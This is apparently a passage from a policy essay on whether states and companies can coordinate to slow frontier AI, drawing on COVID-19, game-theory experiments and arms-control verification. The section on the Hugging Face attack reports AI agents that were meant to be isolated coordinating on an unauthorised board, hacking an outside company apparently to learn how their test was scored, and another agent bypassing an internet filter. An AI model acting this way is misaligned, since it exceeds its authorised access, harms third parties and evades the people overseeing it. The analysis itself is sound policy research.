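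Commitments, notifications and penalties would make this scheme more effective, but they would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. Pleading safety might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence from an association of engineers, which had argued that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently, but a company's lawyers may not want to spend years litigating the question. Congress could largely solve the problem by requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds.

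Some legislators have nevertheless asked AI companies to coordinate, although federal law may forbid it. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged frontier developers to work together. They called coordinated efforts to slow AI "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe".

The same month, Anthropic's chief executive made a detailed proposal for companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that he had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

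Anthropic committed only to the part of the plan it could carry out alone, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Under the plan, companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which they would need the government's help to do. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

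Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported the plan, and that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators too. The American and Chinese governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

Critics asked who would profit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position suits the leader best. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that new companies would struggle to afford to comply with rules that large ones can easily pay to follow.

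A commercial motive does not make the danger less real. A company that makes smoke alarms would profit from a law requiring them, but people would still need protection from fires. But Anthropic's commercial motive is a good reason not to let it write the rules or choose its own inspectors. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator may hesitate to criticise a client that pays it that much.

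On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and give a board committee responsibility for the whole system, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

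The accord is voluntary and unenforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so companies could pass very different checks and all claim to comply. None of its four requirements limits how fast companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which governments could later write into law.

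### Can companies' restraint replace an agreement between states?

Companies might be able to protect the world without a treaty if all the dangerous developers were in one country. The online essay *America First* (mtslive) argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow progress alone.

The United States could probably slow its own AI companies for a while without losing its lead. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and keep advancing at their current speed. American companies could stop completely for nine months, or work at half speed for eighteen, before Chinese developers caught up. They would have longer if Chinese progress depended on copying American models, because Chinese developers would then slow down too. Once Chinese developers had caught up, further American restraint would mainly let them take the lead.

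Restraint within one country also depends on every important company there taking part. The companies can't easily punish one that refuses, except by abandoning their own restraint. Some safety policies already allow for this. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that Anthropic's policy permits lower safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without them. This is understandable for a company that fears being left behind, but it means one careless developer can lead a more cautious company to lower its standards.

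A government can solve this problem at home by binding everyone to the same rules. Amodei has moved towards that view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated November 2026, he called for laws that would require risk assessments and audits and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He still considered a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

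American law cannot bind a Chinese developer, though. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* similarly objects to relying on democracies alone, since an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would also harm countries outside the group. Companies can give states time to reach an agreement, and their work on standards and evaluation could make one easier to write. But if their governments do not use that time, the companies will eventually have to choose between ending their restraint and letting a foreign rival take the lead.

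## What does doubt about the harm do to cooperation?

A government will not give up much to prevent a disaster it doesn't expect. COVID-19 was a new disease in early 2020, but doctors could soon count the people it had killed. Experts still disagree about whether the worst harms from advanced AI will ever happen.

### Counting deaths and forecasting them

Victoria Krakovna (2020) noted in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* that people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020. But evidence of the harm kept arriving whether or not governments wanted it. Wilkinson and colleagues give an official count of more than 7 million deaths, and estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. These figures differ widely, but even the lowest is catastrophic.

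Forecasts about AI differ much more. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that the median expert on its panel saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected this to happen in 2050. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. These are different milestones, but a government that relies on Clark's forecast will think it has about two years to prepare, while one that relies on the median expert's will think it has more than twenty.

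The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But even perfect forecasts of what AI will be able to do would not establish how dangerous it is.

Nate Soares cited estimates of the danger from AI of 2–20% and above 90%. Estimates can differ this much because they multiply the chances of several steps. Suppose an AI takeover requires that AI becomes powerful enough, seeks control, and can't be stopped. An expert who gives these steps chances of 80%, 25% and 10% gets 2%, while one who gives them 95%, 97% and 98% gets about 90%. Epidemiologists could compare COVID-19 with earlier outbreaks, but there has never been an AI takeover to learn from.

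Much of the existing evidence belongs to private companies. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that developers have commercial reasons to hide what their systems can do and security reasons to hide their weaknesses. They argue that states cannot make international agreements without some shared assessment of the risk.

### Shared doubt and disagreement

Two governments that are equally unsure about a danger may still cooperate. In the earlier race model, where winning was worth 40 and a disaster was worth -100, a government expected to gain from racing alone only if it thought the chance of disaster was below 40%. Suppose both governments think the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 80%. The average is 45%, so neither will want to race alone.

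If one government is convinced that the chance of harm is 80% and the other that it is 10%, the average is still 45%, but the second government will race to develop AI, and the first may join in to avoid falling behind. One government that is confident the risk is low can therefore damage cooperation more than doubt shared by all governments.

Doubt also makes it easier for governments to believe what suits them. A leader who wants to build AI quickly can always find a respected expert who thinks the danger is small. Leaders who dismissed the virus soon had to answer for full hospitals, but a leader who dismisses the risk of losing control of AI faces no consequences unless it happens. Krakovna noticed that people who play down the dangers of AI often come across as prudent sceptics, while those who want early action seem to be panicking.

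A different kind of doubt, about who will win the race, can make common rules more attractive. Suppose winning is worth 40 and losing is worth −60, leaving aside the danger of a disaster. A state with a 50% chance of winning would lose 10 on average, so it would prefer an agreement that leaves both sides at zero. If it thinks its chance is 70%, it expects to gain 10 and will refuse the agreement. Rules may therefore be easier to agree on before a clear leader emerges.

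The pandemic gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty will lead countries to cooperate in practice. Rich members of COVAX did not know which vaccines would succeed, but they still placed their own orders.

### An experiment with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how doubt affects cooperation to avert a shared catastrophe. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every member of the group €0.05.

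If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding. If all ten gave 15 chips, each went home with €32.50, and if nobody gave any, each went home with €16. A student who gave nothing while the other nine gave 15 went home with €22.75, so the game was a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do.

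Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss avoided the catastrophe. In each of the two that failed, one student had given far less than promised. When Barrett and Dannenberg made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

Cooperation collapsed when the students knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips. They proposed higher targets than before, about 166 chips on average, and pledged about 158 in total, but contributed only 77. Results were similar when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 made the catastrophe certain. The other four left its chance at 80% or more, and all four then lost the wheel spin that determined the outcome.

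The hidden threshold turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group had contributed 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each student. Together with the usual €0.05 payment, this gave the buyer back €0.20 on a chip that cost €1. The group as a whole got back €2, so each student wanted the others to buy the chips.

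In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tried narrower ranges. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, summarise the results:

| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
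| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested whether a warning could help a group that began unsure how much it had to contribute. Their 240 participants played in groups of six over ten rounds. Some knew that their group had to contribute $120, while others knew only that the required amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these less certain participants learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

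The average probability of avoiding catastrophe was 90% for groups that knew the threshold and 42% for those that remained uncertain about it. It was 38% after the vague warning and 61% after the precise one. The precise warning significantly increased contributions, but with only ten groups in each condition, the improvement from 42% to 61% could have been due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

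Officials can roughly measure the threshold at which an outbreak starts to shrink, but nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people could lose control of it. The American and Chinese proposals call for special attention to models trained with about 10²⁶ calculations. Like the 2°C limit on global warming, that number gives negotiators something to agree on but doesn't mark a known point where disaster begins. A rough threshold may still help, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite evidence that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

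Mengesha applies the 2012 experiment to frontier AI and writes that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The experiment supports only the claim about location, because groups did just as well when they did not know the size of the loss.

But the students in that experiment knew that missing the threshold would cost them at least €10, whereas some people doubt that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Giving 15 chips cost a student €5.25, after subtracting what those chips paid back to her. If she had thought the €15 loss had less than a 35% chance of being real, she would have expected to end up with more money by giving nothing, even if everyone else gave 15. So doubt that the danger is real could also end cooperation, although the experiment did not test this.

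EfD's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed* reports that the experimenters accept that real negotiations are more complex than the game the students played, but think the basic incentive problem is the same. Unlike the students, governments can sign treaties and punish countries that break them. But governments also answer to voters and companies, and some countries will suffer more from a disaster than others. The students also had no reason to suspect that a rival had invented the danger to make them spend their money.

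### When states are unsure of each other's abilities

A state in a race may also be unsure how capable its rival is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), using a model based on the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Two states again choose how much safety to give up for speed, but the state with the better performance is no longer certain to win.

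Each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its level of safety, and state A's chance of winning is

*e*^(*mk*_A) / (*e*^(*mk*_A) + *e*^(*mk*_B)).

Here *m* is how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead matters. If A leads by 0.2, it has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. Cutting corners gains little in the first case and a lot in the second, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

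Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know no one's capability, not even their own, races in which each state knows only its own, and races in which each knows everyone's. The race is at least as safe when states know nothing as when each knows only its own capability. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind can't tell whether cutting corners will help it, so it takes less risk. This supports the idea that states may accept restraint more easily before they know who will win.

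As in the earlier model, learning that a rival is close can make a race more dangerous. But learning that the rival is far ahead or far behind can make it safer, because the leader can be careful without falling behind and the other state has little reason to take risks. In one simulation of bitter rivals, openness was safer than secrecy when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher.

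Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the American response to Soviet boasts about missiles. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that this belief was wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how fear of being behind can drive a race, but building more missiles is not quite the same as building them less safely.

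The states in the model are unsure about capabilities, but they all know how cutting corners affects the chance of disaster. With AI, governments disagree about that risk. One extension comes closer to this situation by letting states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A careful state then becomes less careful when it faces a reckless rival. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would probably have the same effect on a careful rival, even if it cared just as much about its people.

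The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that cannot negotiate or choose what to reveal. It can explain why a government might take risks, but it cannot predict what a president or party leadership will believe.

### Krakovna and Shah on the lessons of COVID-19

In 2020 Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, argued that the pandemic was a bad sign for a slow AI takeoff, in which AI transforms the world over several years rather than suddenly. A slow takeoff should give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. She thought institutions had the same advantages before COVID-19 and largely wasted them.

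Governments had learned from earlier epidemics such as SARS, but the lessons did not fully apply, partly because people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. Western countries had at least a month's warning while it spread in China, yet most failed to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Agreement that the problem was serious also came late. Krakovna expected an even weaker response to AI, because its dangers are harder to see and understand.

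Rohin Shah, who summarised her post in his newsletter on AI safety research, thought the comparison was too pessimistic. He expected that as AI systems became more powerful, they would go wrong for much the same reasons, so researchers could learn from weaker ones. He estimated that most institutions had taken about two months to act on COVID-19. He thought this was too slow for a virus but fast enough for AI, because they would probably have years to respond. He also argued that developers could prevent dangerous AI from being deployed, whereas no one could rule out new diseases.

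After another reader objected, Shah conceded that governments had failed even at familiar problems during the pandemic. Krakovna replied that people could prevent some pandemics too, by limiting contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. She said she was not very confident in the analogy and the pandemic had only slightly changed her view of the risk from AI.

Shah was right that there would be years to act, since more than six have passed. He also said there might be no crisis to make governments hurry, and governments have spent much of that time promoting AI. Krakovna's doubts about consensus have proved more accurate than Shah's optimism. AI systems are far more capable than in 2020, but experts remain divided and President Trump still dismisses the threat.

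The evidence on whether governments learn from experience is mixed. In a later comment, Krakovna wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that they improve with practice. But Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant even though officials knew that early lockdowns worked better. She also complained that nobody had acted on the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory. The American government halted some risky virus research in 2025, which weakens that complaint, but this was five years after the pandemic began.

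### Would a disaster settle the doubt?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on governing AI may become possible only after a crisis. A disaster can make doing nothing look worse than acting, and it can give officials the authority to overrule opponents. For example, the Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to binding agreements on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.

They compare three crises to find out when this works. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at the same time, and officials understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Governments then made the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation, created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter bank rules, known as Basel III.

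WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers for ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. A researcher stopped its spread by buying an internet address. Britain later reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, partly because no international institution was responsible for dealing with them.

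COVID-19 did far more harm than WannaCry, yet Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it produced little or no lasting international system for handling similar threats. They point to quarrels over blame, politicized scientific advice, and the WHO's lack of power to enforce its recommendations. Member states have since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its guidance on sharing vaccines and funding preparation is either missing or not binding.

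Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring agreement if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to respond. They therefore want governments to draft treaties and emergency procedures in advance. In 2016, countries amended the Montreal Protocol to restrict a group of gases used in cooling, and that amendment had been in draft for years.

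Three cases cannot prove that these conditions are sufficient, and an AI disaster might not meet them. If one country's AI damaged another's power grid, for example, the victim might speed up its own AI development instead of negotiating. If humans lost control of an AI, there might be nobody able to negotiate. To help, a crisis would have to be serious enough to convince sceptics but small enough for governments to survive.

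### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face is a partial test of whether a warning can settle doubt about the harm. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

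In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

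The attack makes it hard to deny that AI agents can work together against a real company without anyone telling them to. But people can still disagree about what this means for the worst dangers. Someone who fears a takeover can point out that hundreds of agents attacked an outside company for a goal as minor as a test score. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had asked them to hack, failed to contain them properly and later regained control.

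The attack was also a vague warning, like the less useful of the two warnings in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment. It suggested that a dangerous level of capability might be closer than many people thought, but it didn't show how close.

The attack met few of the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues had set out in March. One American company's AI agents attacked another American company, so the harm was far from equal among the major powers. No international body had the authority to investigate or order changes. The cause did become fairly clear, but only because OpenAI admitted responsibility and let outsiders examine what had happened.

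Companies paused some of their work, but as of early October the attack had not led to binding international limits. US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, Axios reported, and the White House accord that followed was voluntary. The lack of binding limits is weak evidence against the idea that crises bring agreement, because the attack killed nobody and less than three months had passed, while the banking reforms after 2008 took years.

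OpenAI had not solved the problem by September either. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). This fits Krakovna's fear that lessons from one failure would not carry over to the next better than it fits Shah's hope that researchers would learn from weaker systems.

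Other governments learned the cause of the July attack because a company chose to disclose it. A government whose secret military AI had attacked a foreign company would have strong reasons to stay silent. The victim might then blame the wrong country, and governments would argue about who caused the disaster, which could otherwise have settled the argument over AI.

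## Can states check what the others are doing?

At the start of the pandemic, states depended on each other to be honest, much as they depended on OpenAI to be honest after the attack on Hugging Face. But no government can hide a virus for long, because it makes people ill and crosses borders. An AI system inside a guarded data centre may stay secret for as long as its owner likes.

### What states must report about disease

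The International Health Regulations, which the WHO's members revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind nearly every state. A government must assess an unusual outbreak on its territory against a standard checklist. If the outbreak might become an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and case and death counts. Because the 24 hours begin with the assessment, officials can delay the duty to report an outbreak by assessing it later.

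The WHO can also use reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify them. That government has 24 hours to send an initial reply and any information it has. Under the health regulations, "verification" means that a state confirms what is happening on its own territory, whereas in arms control it means that one state checks what another is doing. The WHO can offer to help investigate, but it can't force a government to admit WHO experts.

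Governments have reasons not to report outbreaks. A country that does may lose trade and visitors and take the blame for letting the disease spread. The WHO generally opposes travel bans but, as Busby points out, cannot punish states that impose them.

Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a government 10 in lost trade and travel. Hiding it costs nothing if the outbreak dies out unnoticed, and 30 if it spreads and other countries find out. A government that cares only about these costs will hide the outbreak if it thinks the chance of it dying out unnoticed is more than two in three. If other countries kept their borders open, so that reporting cost only 3, that chance would have to be more than nine in ten. Travel bans therefore give the next government a reason to conceal its outbreak.

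### The first month of COVID-19

The WHO first learned of COVID-19 from public sources rather than a formal notification from Beijing. On 31 December 2019 its office in China noticed a statement about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021). WHO staff also saw a media report about the same cases on ProMED, which collects news of outbreaks. On 21 January 2020 the WHO said there was evidence that the virus was passing between people.

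For several weeks in January, China resisted requests from the WHO and the American Centers for Disease Control to let their experts in. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, travelled to Beijing late that month to negotiate access and praised China's response. On 30 January he declared a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert the regulations then provided. The United States announced restrictions on travellers from China the next day.

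Busby considers this a relatively fast declaration, although the WHO could have made it a week earlier, when China had reported 17 deaths. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the WHO waited until August 2014 to make one, several months after the charity Doctors Without Borders warned that the disease was beyond local control. According to WRVO (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, thought the WHO had waited too long. Both judgements can be right, since the WHO could have acted faster than it usually does and still been too slow for a virus that spread so easily.

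The panel also called February 2020 "a lost month", because national governments wasted time after they had been warned. Better information in January would therefore have helped only governments willing to act on it.

Part of the delay came from the rules themselves. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's description of "two worlds operating at very different speeds". In one, digital tools sift through huge amounts of public information almost instantly, while in the other, officials follow the regulations' step-by-step requirements for confidentiality and verification. A government may report more if doing so doesn't immediately lead to its airports being closed, but confidentiality also makes other countries wait for the information.

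### The WHO's dilemma

The WHO may lose access to a country and its data if it treats the government too harshly, but if it is too gentle, other states may not get accurate information. Busby uses political scientist Paul Poast's account of this dilemma to explain why Tedros publicly praised China while privately asking for entry.

The WHO praised China rather than confronting it, and this approach got experts into the country. A joint mission went in February 2020, and its report gave the world basic information about the disease. Busby thinks China could have refused the mission if the WHO had been more confrontational. But a government deciding how seriously to take the outbreak could read the praise as reassurance. Nobody can know whether pressure in January would have produced more information or less.

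Governments have since amended the regulations. The changes, which took effect in September 2025, added a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, and a committee to help states carry out their duties. The committee cannot enforce anything, and member states rejected a proposal for an earlier warning below the level of an emergency. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments, though most did so only until their parliaments could approve the changes.

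### Why an outbreak is hard to hide

States can learn of an outbreak abroad by testing infected travellers. Thailand confirmed a case of COVID-19 in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January 2020, while China was still keeping foreign experts out. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence two days earlier, which allowed laboratories anywhere to develop a test. Under the International Health Regulations, states should also tell the WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, when they find imported cases that pose a risk to public health.

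Suppose each infected person has a one in 1,000 chance of travelling abroad and testing positive there. With 100 infections, the chance that at least one of them exposes the outbreak is about 10%. With 1,000 infections it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is more than 99%. If infections double every five days, the outbreak grows from 100 to 5,000 in about four weeks. A government can hide such an outbreak long enough to do great harm, but not indefinitely.

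Some outbreaks go unreported because nobody has noticed them. Poor countries often lack the clinics and laboratories to recognise a new disease, and Busby notes that WHO members never gave them the support they needed to build these. Money and training would help, and these governments have little reason to refuse them. In AI, by contrast, the most important secrets belong to rich states and companies, which know what they have and do not want to share it.

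### What outsiders can see of AI

Some parts of AI development are easy to observe. Large data centres need land, cooling and a lot of electricity, so satellites and power companies can help locate them. Only a few firms supply the specialised chips, and sales records show roughly who has bought them. Once a developer releases a model, anyone with access can test it.

But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its computers are training a new model, answering customers' questions or designing weapons. A developer can also use a model internally for months without announcing that it exists. Training methods are even harder to monitor because they consist largely of software and researchers' knowledge. Even the owner may not know everything its AI systems are doing. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work in the Hugging Face attack, and a foreign inspector would have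 known less than OpenAI did.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital and difficult to detect. But the philosopher Toby Ord, in one of the reviewed works, describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He expects key ideas about AI to leak to rivals too, however well a project guards them.

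Leaks of this kind don't replace a public warning. A country that finds an infected traveller has a duty to tell the WHO and usually gains by doing so, but one that steals an AI secret will probably keep quiet to protect its spy and to use what it has learned. Two rivals might therefore know a lot about each other's AI while everyone else knows very little.

### Why close inspection can be dangerous

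States could solve much of this problem by giving inspectors enough access to confirm that they aren't breaking an arms agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, therefore doubt that fear of secret cheating explains why states so seldom agree to limit weapons. They think the main obstacle is that inspections also reveal other military information, as when someone who checks a base for banned missiles learns how to attack it.

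In their model, state A monitors state B, which might secretly build weapons. The figures here are illustrative and treat gains now and gains later as equal. In each period, a secret programme lowers B's payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 60 more to B than being caught, so B's temptation to cheat is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5.

Suppose an agreement leaves the two states 10 better off in total than a conflict would. That is the most A can offer B for complying. B loses this reward if its programme succeeds, because its new weapons then become known, or if A detects the programme first. If A detects an unfinished programme with probability *t*, the chance of losing the reward is 0.1 + 0.9*t*. The agreement deters cheating only if

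(0.1 + 0.9*t*) × 10 ≥ 5,

which requires *t* to be at least 44%. If A's spies and satellites would detect only 20% of such programmes, A needs inspectors.

Now suppose the inspectors could raise *t* to 70%, but what they learned would also make a conflict worth 12 more to A, which is more than the 10 that the agreement saves. A would then do better by starting a conflict than by keeping any agreement that B would accept. B can foresee this, so it refuses the inspections. No agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer a verified one if the inspections revealed nothing else.

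Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of all military build-ups in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq was not hiding forbidden weapons, but other countries took the obstruction as a sign that it was, which contributed to the war of 2003.

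Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. The most successful agreement of the period limited the building of large warships, which foreign spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own. They accepted inspectors only in the rare cases where they thought the inspectors would learn little beyond what they came to check.

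The trade-off is much milder for disease. A doctor who examines patients in a Wuhan hospital learns almost nothing that would help a foreign army. China's reluctance in January 2020 therefore had more to do with embarrassment and economic loss than with military danger, and a few weeks of diplomacy overcame it. Inspecting a laboratory is more sensitive, as the dispute over the virus's origins showed.

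### When civilian and military uses look the same

Two features of a technology affect how severe the trade-off is. If its military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If armed forces and industry use it for many purposes, inspectors with close access learn about much more than the weapon they are looking for.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: states have several ways to check | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
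| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials: states need close inspections and can accept them | Cyber weapons, modern drones and anti-satellite weapons: states have reached almost no agreements |

Nuclear inspections show that states can sometimes check on each other without revealing much about the rest of their military. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but what they see there reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West Germany discussed inspections in 1967, its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that they were not building a bomb.

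Limits on anti-satellite weapons were harder to check. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American space shuttle, which could in principle have served as a weapon. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle would never be used as one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections close enough to help might reveal too much about other American space systems.

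AI, like anti-satellite weapons, seems likely to be hard for states to check. The same model can help a company write software or an army plan an attack, and the difference may be a few lines of instructions. AI is also spreading through whole economies and armed forces, so an inspector who examined it closely could learn much else about them.

This is a strong argument against agreements that permit civilian AI and ban military AI. It applies less to a limit on all very large training runs, because inspectors wouldn't have to find out what a run was for. They would still have to measure the run's size without learning the developer's methods.

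States could also regulate how others use AI instead of what they build. They can observe an attack on a power grid without inspecting the software behind it, although they may struggle to prove who was responsible. But they can respond only after the damage is done. A late response may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would not help against an irreversible loss of control over AI.

A more radical approach would put the dangerous work under an international body. In 1946 the United States proposed giving such a body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Any national project of that kind would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. Hatz writes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve American dominance, and that some researchers have revived the idea for AI.

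### Proposals for checking AI agreements

Researchers have suggested many ways to verify an AI agreement, including remote monitoring, devices attached to chips, and inspections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that many of the ideal technical methods do not work yet. They are still hopeful because states could often make up for missing technology by allowing more access, for example by letting inspectors into data centres.

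If Coe and Vaynman are right, states will probably be least willing to make this substitution. They refused greater access in the other arms races, and a data centre may hold military secrets as well as a company's most valuable property. The technical methods might one day prove a narrow claim, such as how much computing power a developer used, without revealing anything else. Until they work, governments would have to choose between weak checks and intrusive ones.

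*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts, proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. Several layers are useful because they can fail independently. If three independent checks each have a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they have a 78% chance. But if a state finds one way round all three, the chance of catching it is far lower. According to the report, researchers know little about how to combine methods so that they cover each other's weak points without creating new ones. Researchers also haven't worked out many of the practical details, which makes it hard to judge what is feasible.

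The political objections are at least as serious. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that China cannot accept provisions giving third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. Technology that allowed checks without revealing the weights might partly meet this objection. Even a perfect inspection system would not remove the American objection, which is that Washington can regulate its own companies without a treaty.

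In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a country, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to limit their weapons. States that had relied on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored agreement in case those understandings break down, while states that had expected to be deceived may risk an agreement with intensive checks. The United States and China seem closer to the states that expected deception, so they would probably need intensive checks, which are the hardest kind of verification to provide.

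### Which agreements could states monitor?

A natural outbreak is easier to monitor than AI development. An outbreak eventually becomes apparent even if a government tries to hide it, and admitting foreign doctors poses no military threat. States can therefore rely on a promise to report outbreaks in the long run, though a government may still conceal one during the first weeks. Promises about laboratories are less reliable, as the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed, because pathogens in a laboratory can be as hard to check as AI.

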